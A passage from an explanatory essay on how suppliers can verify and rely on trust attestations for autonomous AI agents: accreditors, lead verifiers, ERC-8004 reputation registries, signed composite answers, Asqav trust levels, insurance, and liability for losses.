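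An accreditor goes further and judges the issuers' work or independence. In *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026), an Internet-Draft from the company Certisyn, the protocol's operator designates "issuing partners". A partner may not certify AI systems that it is supplying, integrating or operating for the same client. Each certificate goes into a public registry, which the draft makes the authoritative record.

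The independence rule addresses a real conflict of interest, but the operator still chooses the partners. Hillier also requires that the same claims and evidence always produce the same result, but the draft omits the scoring method, so a supplier couldn't recompute a result from the draft alone. The certificates describe how a company governs its use of AI and don't cover whether a particular agent is safe or correct.

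The blog post *Trust* cites Underwriters Laboratories as a successful precedent. It began testing electrical products as electricity spread through American buildings. Fire insurers wanted fewer losses, so they had reason to care whether the tests worked. Nobody seems to have a comparable record of losses from AI agents yet, which makes it harder for an accreditor to show that its tests prevent such losses.

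### One verifier that collects the results

Sometimes no single organisation has enough information to check all the evidence. Deshpande and colleagues give the example of a data-centre machine with chips from several manufacturers. Each manufacturer may be the only one that knows what its chip should report, and may not want to reveal it. A lead verifier therefore divides the evidence, sends each part to the right specialist and combines their answers. The relying party deals with one service and doesn't need to understand every type of chip.

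The same arrangement would suit a supplier that can't read nine providers' formats. The lead verifier could deliver the combined result in either of two ways:

| Model | How it works | Effect for the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Passport | The agent gets the result and shows it to suppliers | One result can serve many suppliers, but it may be out of date |
| Background check | The supplier sends the agent's evidence to the lead verifier | The result is fresh, but the lead verifier learns which suppliers are considering which agents |

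Deshpande and colleagues let the lead verifier apply its own policies and add claims, so it can reach a verdict that none of the specialists gave. They require the lead verifier to protect its keys but only recommend that its operation be auditable. As with the orchestrator, the supplier can remove most of this power by asking for the specialists' signed results and applying its own rule to them.

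### Evidence on a public ledger

ERC-8004's registries store reviews of agents on public blockchains, but others have to judge the agents. In the first draft of *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) expected a range of specialised services to calculate scores from the reviews. The deployed registry has a function that averages reviews, but Xiong and colleagues explain that the caller has to specify whose reviews to count.

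Suppose three reviewers give an agent scores of 95, 90 and 20. A supplier that trusts the first two gets an average of 92.5, while a bank that trusts the last two gets 55. Both use the same public evidence, and the registry's operator has no say in whom they trust.

Choosing reviewers is harder than choosing providers. Base alone had 3,073 reviewers by May 2026, and on each of the three blockchains at least 98.7% of reviews listed neither a payment nor a task. The first draft required an agent to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback, so the agent controlled who could review it. The deployed registry accepts feedback from any account except the agent's owner or operators, so anyone who can pay the small fee can influence the agent's reviews.

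A supplier with little time may use a ready-made score, such as the one Helixa calculates for agents on Base. Xiong and colleagues recommend building more safeguards into the protocol, including standard scales, a median or trimmed average, and a default filter for groups of related reviewers. These safeguards would protect relying parties that don't choose reviewers carefully, but would give the people who write the defaults more influence over scores.

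Somebody also has to control the registry's code. Mantlescan shows an upgradeable contract at the identity registry's address on the Mantle blockchain, and *ERC-8004 Upgradeable Implementation* describes upgradeable versions of all three registries. An authorised party can replace an upgradeable contract's code without changing its address, and could do so to fix a bug or to change the rules for every agent.

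Developers disagree about whether each blockchain should have only one registry. *ERC-8004 in production* lists advantages of a single registry, such as one address where everyone knows to look, but warns that one owner would control agent identity for the entire chain. One participant in the forum thread *ERC-8004* objected that a single registry would force agents to use one method of finding and identifying each other. Leaving a registry is also difficult, because Ethereum's *ERC-8004* makes the registry's address part of each agent's identifier. An agent that moved to another registry would get a new identifier and have to link its old record to it.

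To connect separate registries, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a "canonical identity layer" on another blockchain, Push Chain, where an agent would register once and link its other identities. This would make an agent's history easier to follow, but would add another registry to depend on.

A registry can also become the standard one without anyone choosing it. In the *ERC-8004* thread, a developer who planned to set up a registry on Base for independent checks of agents' work said this was "explicitly not a canonicity claim". If nobody sets up another, software will probably use that one anyway.

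*ERC-8240*, a related proposal, would record measurements such as "847 jobs, 92% success rate" instead of opinions. Relying parties could then calculate their own scores, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a success.

### What recomputing can prove

MolTrust proposes going further by letting outsiders check how the owner of a marketplace or consortium uses its power to admit agents. Kroehl points out that anyone outsiders ask to measure this becomes a new authority, which he calls the oracle problem. His solution is to publish the data so that anyone can recompute the result.

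The calculation combines the size and concentration limits described earlier with a 31-day waiting period. In Kroehl's pseudocode, any one qualified party can prevent a positive result by objecting during that period.

As with MolTrust's scores, recomputing would catch incorrect arithmetic, but it would not catch false data or show whether the operator had included everyone it should have. At first, only verifiers that had signed data-protection agreements could do the calculation. Kroehl plans to replace those agreements later with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data.

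The calculation also doesn't answer the question Kroehl starts with, because its conditions measure how many independent relying parties have adopted a shared rule. They do not cover admission decisions, so a marketplace could meet every condition and still have wrongly excluded the buyer's agent. To check whether it had, an outsider would need the marketplace's rules, the evidence about that agent and the marketplace's decision.

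### One signed answer

Other services do the combining and give the relying party a single result. Hopley (2026), in *Composite Trust Query Response Format for Agentic-Payment Audit Chains*, describes such a format for records of payments made through x402, a protocol for paying over the web. He writes that regulators, dashboards and other software typically don't want to go through the records themselves. A verifier does it for them and signs one of four answers:

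| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| TRUSTED | The records support a yes |
| PROVISIONAL | Some records are not yet final |
| INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE | The verifier can't tell |
| UNTRUSTED | The records show that the answer is no |

This distinguishes "no" from "can't tell". The response also contains hashes of the question and of the records' starting point, so a relying party that can get the records can check them later. But it doesn't include the verifier's rule, so two verifiers could give different answers about the same records without the responses showing why.

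Hopley acknowledges that an answer is only as trustworthy as its verifier, and recommends that relying parties recheck a sample. If the supplier rechecks a random 5% of answers and the verifier has lied in m of them, the chance of catching at least one lie is

1 − 0.95^m

The chance of catching at least one of 59 lies is 95%, but the chance of catching a single lie about a 4,000-dollar order is only 5%, so the supplier should recheck every answer that a large order depends on.

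Asqav, a company that keeps records of agents' actions, offers an even simpler document. According to Gomes Marques, in *Portable Trust for AI Agents*, it gives each agent one of four levels by published rules:

- L0: no signed activity in the last 30 days.
- L1: at least one signed action in that time.
- L2: the same, and the agent's organisation has at least one policy switched on.
- L3: the same, and no suspension or revocation in the last 90 days.

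An auditor with the records can recalculate the level, which most providers don't allow. However, the rules measure very little of the agent's conduct. As published, they would let a new agent reach L3 on its first day with one signed action and one policy, even one unrelated to spending, because it would have no suspensions yet.

The document names Asqav as the issuer, but it is signed with the agent's key, and the public key comes with it. A supplier would therefore need another way to confirm that the key was genuine. Ethereum's *ERC-8126* would reduce five types of check to a risk score from 0 to 100.

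### The cost of leaving

One way to compare these arrangements is to ask what the supplier would have to replace if it stopped trusting the party in charge.

| Arrangement | What the supplier would have to replace |
|---|---|
| Its own list | One entry |
| A federation or accreditor | The anchor's key, and the vetting of every member it wants to keep |
| A lead verifier | The software that divides the evidence and combines the results |
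| A public ledger | The agents' identifiers and the links to their records |
| A single signed answer | The checks, the rule and possibly the evidence |

A supplier can leave a composite service most easily if it already receives the original attestations. It could save the evidence behind each answer and occasionally run its own gate on that evidence. It would then have a working alternative if the service raised its prices or lost its key.

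### Same evidence, different decisions

Gomes Marques presents Asqav's document as a response to an objection from a discussion about the A2A protocol. The objection is that if every provider adds its own scores and grades, two relying parties can have the same valid, signed evidence and still reach different decisions. He says the missing piece is "decision identity", a way to verify that different representations stand for the same outcome.

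Decifact, a project that is developing a tool for this, defines two decisions D₁ and D₂ as the same if

H(C(D₁)) = H(C(D₂))

C puts the essential content of a decision into a standard form, and H computes its hash. Suppose the supplier and a bank both record "refuse, agent G, 4,000 dollars". The hashes match, even if the two used different software. If C also keeps the reason and their reasons differ, the hashes don't match. If C drops the amount, a refusal of 4,000 dollars matches a refusal of 40 dollars. So somebody has to choose what C keeps, and that choice determines which decisions count as the same.

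Matching hashes show agreement but don't create it. Asqav's document doesn't create it either, because one relying party may require L2 and another L3. Gomes Marques's claim that two verifiers of the document reach the same decision is true only of the signature and the level. They may still disagree about whether to ship the goods.

The natural reply is that different decisions are what local choice means. The supplier breaks even at a 15% risk of not being paid, so it should refuse an agent with a 20% risk. A seller of data files might earn 4 dollars on a good order and lose only 1 on a bad one. At the same 20% risk, it expects to earn

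0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3 dollars

Both companies have read the evidence correctly. If they made the same decision, accepting would cost the supplier an average of 200 dollars an order, and refusing would cost the data seller 3 dollars.

This reply doesn't excuse a supplier whose own gate treats identical orders differently, and a buyer could reasonably complain about that.

### When a common decision is necessary

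An auditor has to be able to reproduce the supplier's decision from its log, but nobody else has to agree with the decision. If the auditor applied different rules, it would be judging the supplier's policy instead of checking whether the supplier had followed it. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes a signed record of who made a decision, what the agent asked to use, the policy's result and the time. This record would help show that the supplier hadn't changed its account later.

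Insurance does require agreement between two parties. Suppose an insurer covers only orders that pass its gate, and the supplier accepts 1,000 orders, of which the insurer's gate would accept 900. The other 100 are uninsured, and the supplier may not find out until it makes a claim. The supplier should run the insurer's gate before shipping and save the result. It could still accept uninsured orders, but it would know which ones they were.

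A chain of agents has a harder problem, because several parties must act for the work to succeed. The buyer's agent might order parts from the supplier, have a workshop modify them and book a carrier. If the supplier, the workshop, the carrier and the bank each independently accept 95% of good orders, all four accept only

0.95^4 = 81%

Worse, the workshop may already have cut the metal by the time the carrier refuses. The four could agree on a minimum rule and apply it once, before anyone does something irreversible. Each could add its own conditions if it checked them before then. A composite answer would be useful if the parties chose the verifier together.

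They would also have to agree on the evidence and the time. If a permit lasts only five seconds, two parties running the same rule two seconds apart could disagree.

### Who pays the providers

At Asqav, the agent's side pays, since issuing a document requires an Enterprise plan, but anyone can verify one without an account. Free verification encourages small suppliers to check documents. But a provider that depends on agents' owners for income has a reason to keep them happy, much like a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rates. Published rules, such as Asqav's, leave less room for favours, though a provider could still write generous rules.

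Providers would have a stronger reason to be accurate if relying parties paid for checks. But the average transaction in the marketplace that Kroehl cites is 30 cents, so nine checks at one cent each would cost almost a third of its value. The same nine cents would be negligible on a 4,000-dollar order. Paid checks may therefore become normal for large orders, while relying parties use whatever checks are free for small ones.

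Insurers could pay for the checks, as fire insurers had reason to do for electrical testing. They lose money if a bad agent passes, so they want accurate checks. But they don't earn the supplier's 600 dollars on a good order, so they would tend to prefer a gate that refuses too many agents. If a few insurers covered most suppliers, their list of accepted providers would become the default for the whole market.

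### Who answers for a loss

Suppose every attestation was favourable, the supplier shipped the goods and the buyer never paid. There may be nobody to blame, because a few orders from agents with good scores go badly even when the provider assessed the risk correctly.

In other cases somebody did make a mistake. If provider A confirmed a false identity, the supplier might have a claim against A, but the claim is probably weak if the supplier used a free service and had no contract. If the agent misread its instructions, the supplier's best claim is probably against the buyer. The supplier would need to prove that the buyer authorised the agent to place such an order, and a signed mandate is more useful for this than a high trust score.

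The buyer may then be unable to recover the money from the company that sold it the agent. *Settlement Without Proof*, a newsletter post, relays an analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance of agreements for AI agents. Under most current technology contracts, the seller's standard disclaimers typically leave the customer liable if an agent wrongly authorises a payment or misprices a product.

Attestation providers also try to limit their responsibility. Kroehl compares MolTrust to a certificate authority and argues that the duty of human oversight under the EU's AI Act falls on a relying party that uses the protocol to control its own high-risk agents. This is his own reading of the Act, and it benefits his company. It also covers only a company's own agents, so it doesn't settle who pays when a supplier accepts somebody else's agent.

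A provider could promise to cover losses, but it would have to charge for the promise. If 2% of orders go bad and each costs the supplier 3,400 dollars, covering all of them would cost an average of

0.02 × 3,400 = 68 dollars per order

If the provider covered only losses caused by its own mistakes, and those were a tenth of the total, the cost would be 6.80 dollars. An attestation that is free or costs a few cents can't include either promise. Before relying on a provider, the supplier should find out which losses that provider will cover, then insure the remaining risk or include it in its prices.
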